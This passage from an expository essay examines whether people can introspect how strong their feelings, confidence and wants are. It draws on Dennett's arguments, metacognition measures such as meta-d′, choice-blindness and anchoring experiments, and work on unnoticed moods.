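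Comparing differences in strength is more controversial. In 1854 the logician George Boole denied that the strength of an expectation, considered as an emotion, was "capable of being referred to any numerical standard". Henri Bergson, in *Time and Free Will* (1889), described pricking one hand with a pin, deeper and deeper. One feels a tickle, then a touch, then a prick, then a pain at one point, and finally a pain that spreads. Bergson thought these were different sensations, not increasing amounts of one. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether two of the steps are equal. But a change of kind doesn't rule out a change of amount. A trumpet's tone changes as it gets louder, and we can still measure its loudness.

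Ng offers two candidates for a zero point. The easier one to find is the absence of any pleasant or unpleasant feeling. The other is a balance between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which a runner might have if she loves the view while her legs ache. These feelings can balance only if pleasure and discomfort have amounts on a common scale, and someone who doubts that differences in pleasure are comparable will doubt this too.

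### The coffee tasters

All these comparisons assume that a feeling has a strength apart from the person's reaction to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned that assumption in *Quining Qualia* (1988), with a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn. Both loved their employer's coffee when they started work six years ago, and neither enjoys it now. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but his standards have risen. Sanborn says his standards are the same but something has gone wrong with his sense of taste, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

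Suppose the strength of a man's enjoyment is the quality of the taste minus the standard he judges it by. Six years ago the taste was 70 and the standard 40 for both men, so their enjoyment was 30. Now it is −5. If Chase is right about himself, his taste is still 70 and his standard has risen to 75. If Sanborn is right, his standard is still 40 and his taste has fallen to 35. But either man could be wrong, and both numbers could have changed, for example to 55 and 60, which also gives −5.

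Memory may not settle whether a taste has changed. Chase thinks that today's taste matches the one he remembers, but he would also think so if the taste and his memory of it had slowly changed together. Other people could test Sanborn, and if he can no longer tell apart coffees that he used to distinguish, his sense of taste has probably changed. But Dennett thinks such tests show how little authority the tasters have over the question. Changes may also occur partway between the tongue and the judgment, and it isn't clear whether these would be changes in the taste or in the reaction to it.

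Dennett suspects that the distinction itself is confused. People often say that beer is an acquired taste, but a man who has come to like it may deny that he likes the taste he had at his first sip. If it still tasted like that, he says, he wouldn't drink it. How the beer tastes to him seems to include how much he likes it. If so, Chase and Sanborn may know roughly how much they enjoy the coffee, and there may be no further fact about how much of the change was in the taste. (People who rate their happiness can also change their standards, which affects what their answers mean.)

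### Edited before or rewritten after

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett applied a similar argument to experiences that last less than a second. Suppose a woman without glasses runs past you, and a moment later you sincerely say she was wearing glasses, because you have confused her with someone you saw earlier. You may have seen her correctly, and your memory may have changed immediately afterwards. Dennett calls this explanation *Orwellian*, after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites old newspapers. Or your brain may have added the glasses before you became conscious of her, so that you did experience seeing a woman with glasses. He calls this *Stalinesque*, after trials staged with false evidence.

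His main example comes from an experiment by the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau. They flashed a red spot and then, a fraction of a second later, a green spot a short distance away. People reported a single spot that moved across and turned green halfway. But they couldn't have known that the color would change to green until the green spot appeared. Either the brain delayed the experience until it had received both flashes and filled in the movement, or people experienced two separate flashes and immediately misremembered them.

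The same two explanations apply to strength. A patient has an injection, the nurse says cheerfully that it is over, and the patient says that it hurt only a little, perhaps 20 out of 100. The pain may have been 50, and her memory of it may have fallen to 20 before she spoke. Or the nurse's remark may have influenced her brain before the pain became conscious, so that she never felt more than 20. She can't tell which happened by introspecting, because in either case she now has the same memory and makes the same judgement. Asking her to answer faster doesn't help, because her memory could always have changed even faster.

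Dennett concluded that over such short times there is no fact about which explanation is correct. The brain processes a stimulus in many places at once, and he denied that the result becomes conscious at any one moment. If there is no such moment, a change can't come before or after it. The patient's pain would then have no exact strength apart from what she is disposed to judge and do about it.

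Realists about experience accept that her report fits both explanations, but deny that this shows there is no fact about which is true. They say a pain of 50 that someone immediately forgets is worse than a pain of 20, even if nobody can ever tell which she had. They object that Dennett assumes someone could detect any difference in experience. He accepted something close to this, and called his position "first-person operationalism". His position is a stronger version of the premise that people can usually detect the exact strengths of their mental states, because it rules out experiences that a person has but doesn't believe she has.

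Realists can also look for evidence beyond the patient's report. If some kind of brain activity reliably accompanied pain in clear cases, and varied in strength with the pain, a scientist could measure it just after the injection. Strong activity that quickly faded would suggest that the patient felt a pain of 50 and forgot it. Dennett would reply that the scientist had merely decided which activity to count as the pain. To answer him, realists would need a reason to think that this activity is the pain itself rather than an earlier stage of processing or a later reaction.

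The dispute is only about short periods. If someone writes in her diary every day of a holiday that she is miserable, and a year later remembers the holiday as delightful, Dennett agrees that she was miserable at the time and that her memory has changed.

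## Experiments on confidence

Confidence is easier to test than pain, because a belief is either true or false, while nobody can show that a patient is wrong to say an injection hurt 20 out of 100. If a woman taking a long quiz says she is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. If only 60 are, she is overconfident.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) quotes an early psychologist, Henmon, who found that people are right more often when they are confident, but that their confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy. Most later research has had similar results. However, these experiments compare a person's confidence ratings with whether her answers are correct, not with her credences, and someone can be very overconfident and still know exactly how confident she is.

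### From evidence to a rating

Psychologists usually analyse such experiments with signal detection theory, a model of how people decide when their evidence is unclear. (Morales applied the same model to introspection.) Suppose Maya glimpses two circles filled with dots and has to say which has more dots. The glimpse gives her evidence, *x*, which is positive if it favours the right-hand circle and negative if it favours the left. The evidence is noisy, so the same two circles give a different value of *x* each time she looks.

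The values of *x* form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is *d′*/2 when the right-hand circle has more dots and −*d′*/2 when the left-hand circle has more. The distance between the two averages, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well Maya can tell the circles apart. She answers "right" if *x* is above 0 and "left" if it is below. If *d′* is 0, she is guessing. If *d′* is 1, she is correct 69% of the time, and if it is 2, 84% of the time.

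To rate her confidence, she also needs to decide how far from 0 the evidence must be before she calls herself confident. These cut-off points are called criteria. Suppose she says "high" whenever *x* is more than 1 away from 0 in either direction, and "low" otherwise. With a *d′* of 1, she will say "high" after 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones. If she moves the criteria to 0.5 away from 0, the figures rise to 72% and 51%. She sounds more confident, although her evidence and her answers haven't changed.

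### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A person's ratings can be good in two ways. She is well *calibrated* if her stated probabilities match how often she is right. She has high *metacognitive sensitivity* if her ratings distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. ("Metacognition" means monitoring one's own mental processes.)

Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who gets 60% of her answers right, and says "90%" after every right answer and "80%" after every wrong one. She is badly calibrated, since her average confidence is 86%, but anyone who knew her habits could tell from her ratings which answers were right. The Brier score is the average squared distance between a person's stated probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. Hers is 0.26. Someone with the same answers who said "60%" every time would do slightly better, at 0.24, despite having no idea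 which of them were right. A single score can therefore fail to show how well someone can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, which is the ability that matters most for self-knowledge.

Metacognitive sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. A person who guesses every time can't tell which guesses were right. To allow for this, the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau imagined an ideal rater whose ratings use all the evidence behind her choices. They defined *meta-d′* as the *d′* this rater would need for her ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the real person's do.

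Dividing a person's meta-*d′* by her *d′* gives a measure of her metacognitive efficiency. If her *d′* is 2 and her meta-*d′* is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. On the usual reading, she has lost 30% of the evidence behind her choices by the time she rates her confidence.

But a ratio below 1 can also arise because Maya's criteria wander. She may know perfectly well how strong her evidence is, and still call the same strength "high" on one trial and "low" on the next. As Fleming and Lau point out, meta-*d′* can't distinguish wandering criteria from extra noise in the evidence, which would make it hard for her to discern how strong her evidence was.

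### One rating, different states of mind

People can also give confidence as a probability. If each circle is equally likely to have more dots, then in the model the natural logarithm of the odds that the right-hand circle has more is *d′* times *x*. Suppose Maya's *d′* is 1 and her evidence *x* is 1.6. The log odds are then 1.6, so the odds are about 5 to 1 and her confidence is about 0.83.

Leah's *d′* is also 1, but she overestimates her eyesight and takes her *d′* to be 2. When her evidence is only 0.8, she multiplies it by 2 and also arrives at a confidence of 0.83. If she knew her true *d′*, her confidence would be 0.69.

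The two women give the same rating based on very different evidence. Over many trials, an experimenter could tell them apart, because when they said "83%", Maya would be right 83% of the time and Leah only 69%. Ruth judges her eyesight correctly and has the credence she should, but she exaggerates it when she speaks, doubling the log odds.

| | Evidence | *d′* she assumes | Credence | What she says | How often she is right when she says it |
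|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1.6 | 1 | 0.83 | 83% | 83% |
| Leah | 0.8 | 2 | 0.83 | 83% | 69% |
| Ruth | 0.8 | 1 | 0.69 | 83% | 69% |

Leah and Ruth would give identical ratings on every trial. Leah reports her credence accurately but has the wrong credence, while Ruth has the right credence but misreports it. Meta-*d′* doesn't distinguish them, because all three women give higher ratings to stronger evidence and so have a ratio of 1. Bets might separate Leah from Ruth, but only if the experimenter also knew how much each wanted to win.

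Leah's kind of mistake could be common. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, simulated people whose evidence was equally noisy but who had different beliefs about how noisy it was. These differences in belief alone produced patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence like those psychologists find in real people.

### Ratings across tasks and days

If people have a general ability to judge their own confidence, those who are good at it in one task should be good at it in others. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 181 young adults in Grenoble. Each participant did four tasks, each with 40 two-choice questions. They remembered which words they had seen together, answered general knowledge questions, said which of two circles had more dots, and added up the numbers in strings such as 7A5N2 while remembering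 the letters. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

People who were more confident than others in one task tended to be more confident in the rest. Their metacognitive efficiency (meta-*d′*/*d′*) was also significantly correlated for five of the six pairs of tasks, including some pairs for which accuracy was not. This suggests that something about how people rate their confidence carries over from memory to vision. It could be a general skill at judging how strong one's evidence is, or a general habit of using a scale consistently. Mazancieux and colleagues got this result from an analysis that replaced the one they had preregistered.

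One reason for the change was that a participant who said "0%" may have had a credence of 0.5. The instructions said that "0%" meant a guess, and a guess between two answers is right half the time. Mazancieux and colleagues had planned to measure overconfidence by subtracting each person's accuracy from their average rating, but they gave this up because they couldn't assume that everyone had read the scale in the same way.

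The questions also varied in difficulty. One circle always had 50 dots, and the other had from 25 to 75. An onlooker can see that 25 against 50 is easier than 49 against 50, so he could have predicted some of the participants' mistakes. If every question is equally hard, he can't use difficulty to predict them. Fleming and Lau attribute the remaining variation in accuracy and confidence to noise inside the person. If a participant's confidence ratings still distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones, she has information about her own state that the onlooker lacks, unless he can infer it from her hesitation.

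Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, analysed an experiment of this kind. Seventy people each judged 3,000 times over six days whether a grid contained more X's or O's, always at the same difficulty. Their meta-*d′* averaged 1.14, so their confidence ratings carried information about which answers were right.

Rahnev used this and five other datasets to compare 17 measures of metacognition. To check that each measure detects poor ratings, he lowered confidence by one point after some right answers and raised it by one point after some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. The average meta-*d′*, for example, fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he changed 2% of the ratings, and to 0.72 when he changed 6%.

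He then checked whether the measures give a person the same score twice. With samples of 100 trials, scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials had an average correlation of 0.86. With 50 trials, it was only 0.42. Mazancieux and colleagues had fewer than 50 trials for each task, though their statistical method partly makes up for this by estimating everyone's scores together. *Measuring metacognitive performance* had found the ratio less reliable even with several hundred trials, which Rahnev attributes to its use of experiments that mixed different conditions.

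Scores from different days agreed much less. For meta-*d′*/*d′*, the reliability from one day to another was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One day's score is therefore a poor guide to another's. For average confidence, reliability was above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. How confident people say they are seems to be a stable habit, but how efficiently their ratings track their accuracy may not be. Low reliability can also mean that people differ too little for the measure to rank them, and only the X's and O's experiment had enough data from different days.

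Rahnev still recommends the ratio as a default measure, but he warns that a value below 1 does not necessarily mean evidence was lost. Mixing easy and hard questions can also inflate the ratio.

### Cues, feelings and one's own choices

The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people judge their own memories from cues. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites his 1997 work as evidence that what looks like introspection of memory can come from shallow cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself. For example, a student who has just reread a chapter may be sure she will remember it because every sentence looks familiar. But sentences she has just read will look familiar even if she later forgets them.

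If confidence depends on such cues, people should judge their memories better when the cues are better. Fleming and Lau describe a classic finding that people predict more accurately what they will remember if they wait a while after studying. Presumably the delay means they have to retrieve the material from long-term memory, and whether they succeed is a better sign of later recall than how familiar the material feels. Fleming and Lau caution that many classic findings rely on a correlation that also changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

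Koriat's account is about how people become confident, not how they find out that they are confident. The student is wrong about her memory, but she is confident that she will remember the chapter and may know exactly how confident she is. Evidence that confidence follows misleading cues therefore counts against the idea that people can inspect their memories, but not against the idea that they can introspect their credences.

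Some of these cues may reach people as feelings. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* discusses "epistemic feelings", which track how smoothly or reliably a mental process is going without the person reflecting on it. A feeling of uncertainty, for instance, makes someone more likely to stop and look for more information. Shea suggests that inferences come with such feelings too, which would explain why a reader can understand every line of a proof and still have no sense that one line follows from the last. Ramsey's objection that people often feel nothing about what they believe most firmly doesn't rule this out, because these feelings accompany the process of recalling or inferring something, and a belief can last long after that process ends.

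A person's own choices may also influence her confidence. In a *first-order* model, as Fleming and Daw call it, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence rating. The model for Maya's dots is an example. A person who worked this way could never be less than 50% confident in her answer, because if the evidence favoured the other answer she would have chosen that one. But people often realise they have just pressed the wrong button, so their confidence can fall below 50%.

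One explanation is that more evidence reaches them after they choose. Another is Fleming and Daw's *second-order* model, in which the choice and the rating depend on separate but related evidence. The person then evaluates her own choice much as she would evaluate someone else's, by combining the evidence behind her rating with what she knows about the chooser's reliability. Suppose the two pieces of evidence are independent and the one behind her rating is perfectly neutral. Before choosing, she would think each circle equally likely to have more dots. But if she then finds herself choosing the right-hand circle, and knows that she answers 69% of such questions correctly, she should be 69% confident in her choice.

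This model predicts that people's confidence ratings will distinguish right answers from wrong ones better if they choose an answer before rating their confidence. Fleming and Daw worked this out before learning that Siedlecka and colleagues had already tested it. Participants studied an anagram, then saw a word and had to decide whether it was the solution. Ratings made after the decision distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ratings made before it. They were also lower on average, as the model predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who rate later also have longer to think, which might explain part of the improvement.

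*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two further experiments, in which people's ratings were more efficient when they had information about their own response. Overall confidence fell in only one of the two.

If Fleming and Daw are right, some of what makes a rating accurate doesn't come from introspection. Maya can use her own answer as evidence, as can anyone else who hears it. Some Bayesians hold a similar view, that people learn their own credences the same way they learn other people's. But this can't fully explain how accurate her ratings are, since an onlooker who heard all her answers to equally hard questions still wouldn't know which ones to doubt.

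### Rounded answers

Some imprecision comes from the scale. Participants in Grenoble had to answer in multiples of ten, and people may also round when free to give any number. If Maya rounds to the nearest ten, she will say "80%" whenever her credence is between 0.75 and 0.85. With a *d′* of 1, that range corresponds to evidence from about 1.1 to 1.7.

An answer of "50%" is especially hard to interpret. Someone may say it about a fair coin because her credence is 0.5, and about an election in a country she has never heard of because she has no idea who will win. Answers of the second kind can make people look badly calibrated. If people say "50%" about 100 events they know nothing about, and ten of the events happen, an experimenter will conclude that they greatly overestimated the chances, even if none of them thought the events were as likely to happen as not.

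Experimenters could test how fine people's degrees of confidence are by asking for precise numbers and checking whether people are right more often when they give higher ones. If a perfectly calibrated person says "70%" about some answers and "80%" about others, an experimenter would need roughly 300 answers at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. For "83%" and "84%", the experimenter would need more than 20,000 at each level. In the six experiments Rahnev analysed, no one completed more than 4,900 trials in total. An experiment of that size that found no difference between 83% and 84% would therefore be very weak evidence that people can't tell such degrees of confidence apart.

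### Asking people how vague they are

An experimenter can ask people for a range instead of one precise number. Lyon asked 350 people in the United States to forecast 30 events, such as whether Egypt would release some detained journalists by a certain date. For each event, they gave a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess.

Lyon tested whether the ranges would help him combine the forecasts. He gave each best guess a weight of 1 minus the width of its range. Suppose Ann's best guess is 0.8, with a range of 0.7 to 0.9, and Bob's is 0.4, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Ann's guess gets a weight of 0.8 and Bob's gets 0.4, so their combined forecast is 0.67, compared with 0.6 if the two guesses count equally. Across the 30 questions, weighting the guesses this way improved the average Brier score by 7.64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.20% to 11.07%.

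People who gave narrower ranges tended to make better guesses, so the ranges were not arbitrary. The best guesses also contained information that the ranges didn't. When Lyon replaced each best guess with the midpoint of its range, the combined forecasts were 3.22% worse, although the confidence interval ran from 0.22% to 6.22%. Someone who gives a range of 0.55 to 0.9 and a best guess of 0.8 therefore seems not to be choosing 0.8 arbitrarily from within the range.

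This was a single experiment, and Lyon says others should repeat it. His method also compares different people's answers to the same question. Ann may give a narrow range because she knows that she follows Egyptian politics. Her range would then reflect her judgment of how much she knows rather than of how vague her credence is. A better test of self-knowledge would compare each person's narrow ranges with her own wide ones, on questions she knows equally much about.

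Lyon thinks the ranges reflect credences that are themselves vague, but people with exact credences could produce the same results. Bob might have an exact credence of 0.4 and give a wide range because he can't introspect it precisely, or because, as in Carr's account of the jellyfish and the toothpaste, he is unsure whether 0.4 is the credence he ought to have. As long as people with less information are also less sure what their credence is or ought to be, narrower ranges will accompany better forecasts.

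## Experiments on motives and wants

An experimenter can check a confidence rating against the right answer, but has no similar way to check what someone says about their motives. If a shopper says she chose a coat for its cut, nobody can look up whether she did. Psychologists instead change one feature of a situation for some people and not for others. If the two groups then behave differently, the researchers compare that difference with what people say influenced them.

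A shopper might not know which of two coats she prefers, how strongly she prefers it, or why. Most of the famous experiments test whether people know why they prefer something, so they give only indirect evidence about how precisely people know the strength of their wants.

A shopper may also have had no preference before anyone asked. Some economists think people have stable values, which they discover as they gain experience of choosing. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein think people often construct a value when asked for one. If the price a shopper would pay varies with the wording of the question, she may be misreading a value she already had or making up a new one each time.

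### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a test they ran in a shop under the guise of a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In a similar test with four different nightgowns, the 378 participants also favoured the right-hand end.

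Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. People answer "why" questions, on this view, by applying theories of behaviour that they share with everyone around them. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that her worst enemies weren't there. (Carruthers makes a similar claim about knowledge of one's own beliefs and wants.)

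If this is right, an outsider who shares the theory should do just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence their judgements.

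For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations with the real effects ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This comparison is a useful test of privileged access, but many studies of introspection omit it.

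### What the stockings leave open

Each of these correlations is based on only five details. If we treat the five as a sample of all the details a file might contain, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics have also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant study found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons.

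The results are also averages over groups. In another study, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. These pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. So about half of the people who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and if they denied that the word pairs had influenced them, they were right. The averages don't show which people these were. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports.

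The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to, during a task or immediately after it. For example, someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head can say each intermediate number as she reaches it. But if the experimenter asks about something she never attended to, or asks her to explain herself, she has to infer an answer. A shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings has no memory of its influence to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptical readings of the stockings study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about.

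By Ericsson and Simon's standard, a smoker's report of how badly she wants a cigarette now should be more trustworthy than her explanation of why she wants it. Nisbett and Wilson could agree, since they accept that people know their own sensations, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

The stockings study therefore shows that the shoppers did not know what caused their choice. They knew which pair they had picked, and nobody asked them how much better they thought it was. Their preferences do look constructed, since the stockings were identical, but a shopper could still have known precisely how slight her new preference was.

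### The swapped photographs

The stockings study could not show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

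The team analysed 354 swaps after dropping two people who saw how the trick worked. People noticed 46 of the swaps (13%) at the time. Including any they reported afterwards, even when looking through the photographs for ones that might have been switched, they noticed at most 26%. They noticed somewhat more with unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces were less alike. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

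People explained the choices they hadn't made as readily as the ones they had. Independent raters found no difference in how detailed, emotional or certain the two sets of explanations were. Some people gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, including one who praised a woman's smile while holding a picture of the solemn woman they had rejected.

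Johansson and colleagues call this effect *choice blindness*, and later experiments support it. A second experiment, with 80 people, found a similar detection rate of 27.5% (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*). The same team later swapped jams and teas, and people noticed no more than a third of those swaps. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people miss the swaps even when experimenters take account of attention, involvement in the task and social pressure.

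Giving dark hair as the reason for choosing a blonde is a clear mistake about a cause. It is less clear whether these people were ignorant of their preferences. They may have known which face they preferred when they chose, and forgotten two seconds later. They may also have had hardly any preference, since the team had roughly matched the pairs for attractiveness. If someone's liking is 61 for one face and 60 for the other, and her introspection is noisy, she can choose the first slightly more often than chance and still find nothing odd about having chosen the second.

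That explanation assumes a hidden value that people can't read precisely. But choice blindness is also consistent with people constructing the value instead. Johansson and colleagues report that the swaps could change what people chose later, as if being told "you chose this one" had helped create a preference. Asking people before any swap how much they preferred each face would have helped separate these explanations. If people missed swaps between faces they had rated 80 and 30, imprecision could hardly be the reason.

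### Half an hour with an interviewer

Most people do not examine their choices very hard while chatting to an experimenter. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students, again with three swaps each. The experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way after two of the swaps, but after the other left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

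The interviewer took the student back to the moment of choosing the face, with questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What do you look at first?" She never asked why the student had chosen it, and if the student began to justify the choice or to generalise, she steered the conversation back to that moment. The student turned the photograph over only at the end.

The students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after an interview, and 16 of 48 (33%) without one. (The totals vary by one or two trials within the paper.) These figures include students who picked out the photograph only after learning about the trick. If we count only students who noticed at once, or who immediately identified the photograph when the trick came up, the rates were 68% and 19%. The difference is still large, even though the interviewed students had gone far longer without seeing the face.

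Petitmengin and colleagues infer that people can learn to observe how they decide, and that the students' descriptions in the interviews were reliable. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because a student only has to remember the face to detect a swap, and she had spent half an hour picturing it. Detecting the swap doesn't confirm her account of how she chose, such as imagining saying hello to each woman. They suggest comparing such accounts with recordings of eye movements, which could at least show where people looked first. The interviewer also knew which photographs were false, so she may have unintentionally encouraged students to be suspicious.

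The students had no training in introspection, so the skill was in the questioning. If the finding holds up, failures in ordinary conversation don't show the limits of what people can know about their choices. The finding also suggests that the people in the original experiment had formed a preference and could have recalled it. But nobody in the interviews had to say how strong a preference was. Half an hour of questions might help someone distinguish a liking of 61 from one of 60, or it might lead her to invent a difference.

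### Wanting without liking

A person might judge how much she wants something by imagining how much she would enjoy it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that this can be badly inaccurate because wanting and liking depend on partly different systems in the brain. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, make no effort to eat and will starve beside food, but they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of enjoying it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson explain addiction similarly, as a craving that can grow without any increase in pleasure.

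Wanting in this sense is a pull towards something. It differs from utility, which represents everything that influences a person's choices. An addict may feel a strong pull towards a drug and still choose to stay away from it.

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested whether something people don't see can change how much they want a drink. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them say whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, another face with a happy, neutral or angry expression appeared for 16 milliseconds. The students couldn't identify these hidden faces better than chance. Afterwards they could pour and drink as much fruit-flavoured drink as they liked.

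The faces affected only thirsty students. For someone well above average in thirst, the team estimated that happy faces led to pouring 79 millilitres and drinking 46, while angry faces led to pouring 37 and drinking 12. But the students' mood ratings didn't change significantly. Among the thirsty, ratings were slightly lower after the happy faces, at 1.70 compared with 2.34 on a scale from −5 to 5.

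In a second study, 29 students took a single sip and then said what they would pay for a can. Among those who answered immediately, very thirsty students would pay an estimated 38 cents after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Very thirsty students also said they wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, but only a sip or two after angry ones. The faces did not significantly affect how delicious the students found the drink or how they rated 20 aspects of their mood.

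Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, had already argued that people can have an unconscious "liking", a positive reaction that they don't feel. How Emotions Are Made, in *Affective realism*, offers a rival reading, that people do feel the reaction and are unaware only of where it came from and what it influences. If so, one might expect their mood ratings to change, unless the change was too small to register. In the second study, average mood on an index from −4 to 4 was 1.18 after happy faces and 1.14 after angry ones, but the margins of error allow a true difference of up to about a quarter of a point. A feeling too faint to show up in the ratings might still make a thirsty person pour a little more.

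The second study also suggests that these people knew what they wanted. When the faces made them want more of the drink, they said they wanted more. But they didn't know the cause, and their ratings of mood and taste would have been a poor guide to how strongly they wanted it. The drink's value to them seems to have changed for a short time, rather than being fixed and misread, because students who filled in the mood questionnaire first showed no effect on price.

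These studies were small, and the effects appeared only in the first round of testing. Winkielman and Yekaterina Gogolushko reported in 2018 that briefly shown faces again influenced how much people consumed, but confirmation from an independent laboratory would be more persuasive.

### Prices from arbitrary numbers

People also seem to be poor judges of how strongly a piece of information has influenced them. In an unpublished experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students guessed how the average student would behave in three studies, and some of them first learned how one student had behaved. That information sometimes had a huge influence on their guesses and sometimes had none, but they reported relying on it moderately every time.

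The economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used such a number, known as an anchor, to influence what people would pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), they asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of several products at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

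The order of the prices was much more sensible than their size. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and then said how much money they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more to listen for longer. Everyone had just heard the noise, so they could hardly have relied on the first offer to learn what it was like.

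These results appear to be direct evidence that people do not know the strength of their wants precisely. Suppose a student knows only that the keyboard is worth between $15 and $60 to her, and the trackball between $8 and $30. If an anchor of 10 leads her to name a price a tenth of the way up each range, she will offer about $20 for the keyboard and $10 for the trackball. If an anchor of 90 leads her to go nine tenths of the way up, she will offer about $56 and $28. Her prices nearly triple, but she still offers about twice as much for the keyboard.

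The ranges could describe her uncertainty about two exact values, or her wants could be no more exact than the ranges. Ariely and his colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They think people begin with no definite price in mind, take the first one from whatever is at hand, and then keep later prices consistent with it. But we should expect prices to move with an anchor on either account.

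The size of the effect is also in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), the effect was smaller than the original and not statistically significant. The students' ranges may therefore be much narrower than $16 and $56 suggest.

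One could learn more by lending each student the keyboard for a month and then asking for a price again, without an anchor. If the students had exact values all along, their new prices should no longer depend on their social security numbers. But the dependence could also disappear because they formed those values during the month, as they got used to the keyboard.

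## What numbers on happiness surveys measure

The business students who priced keyboards and trackballs put them in a sensible order, even though an arbitrary number influenced how much they offered for each. Happiness ratings could have the same weakness. Researchers ask thousands of people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction, often from 0 to 10, and average the answers to compare groups, such as people with and without jobs. Some governments use the results to judge whether a policy is worth its cost.

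A man who is tense all day without noticing it may sincerely answer 8. A woman may know exactly how content she is, but answer 7 where someone equally content would answer 9. Better introspection would help only the man, because the woman's problem is how she turns a feeling into a number.

### Unnoticed moods

In *Do we know how happy we are?*, the philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people are often wrong about their own past and present feelings. He calls this affective ignorance, and thinks moods are especially easy to miss. A toothache is hard to ignore, but a vague anxiety can make a whole day worse without the person ever thinking about it.

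Haybron compares this to living with a refrigerator that whines. After a while you stop noticing the noise, and if someone asked how you felt, you would say you were fine. Then the compressor stops, and the silence is such a relief that you realise the noise had been spoiling your morning.

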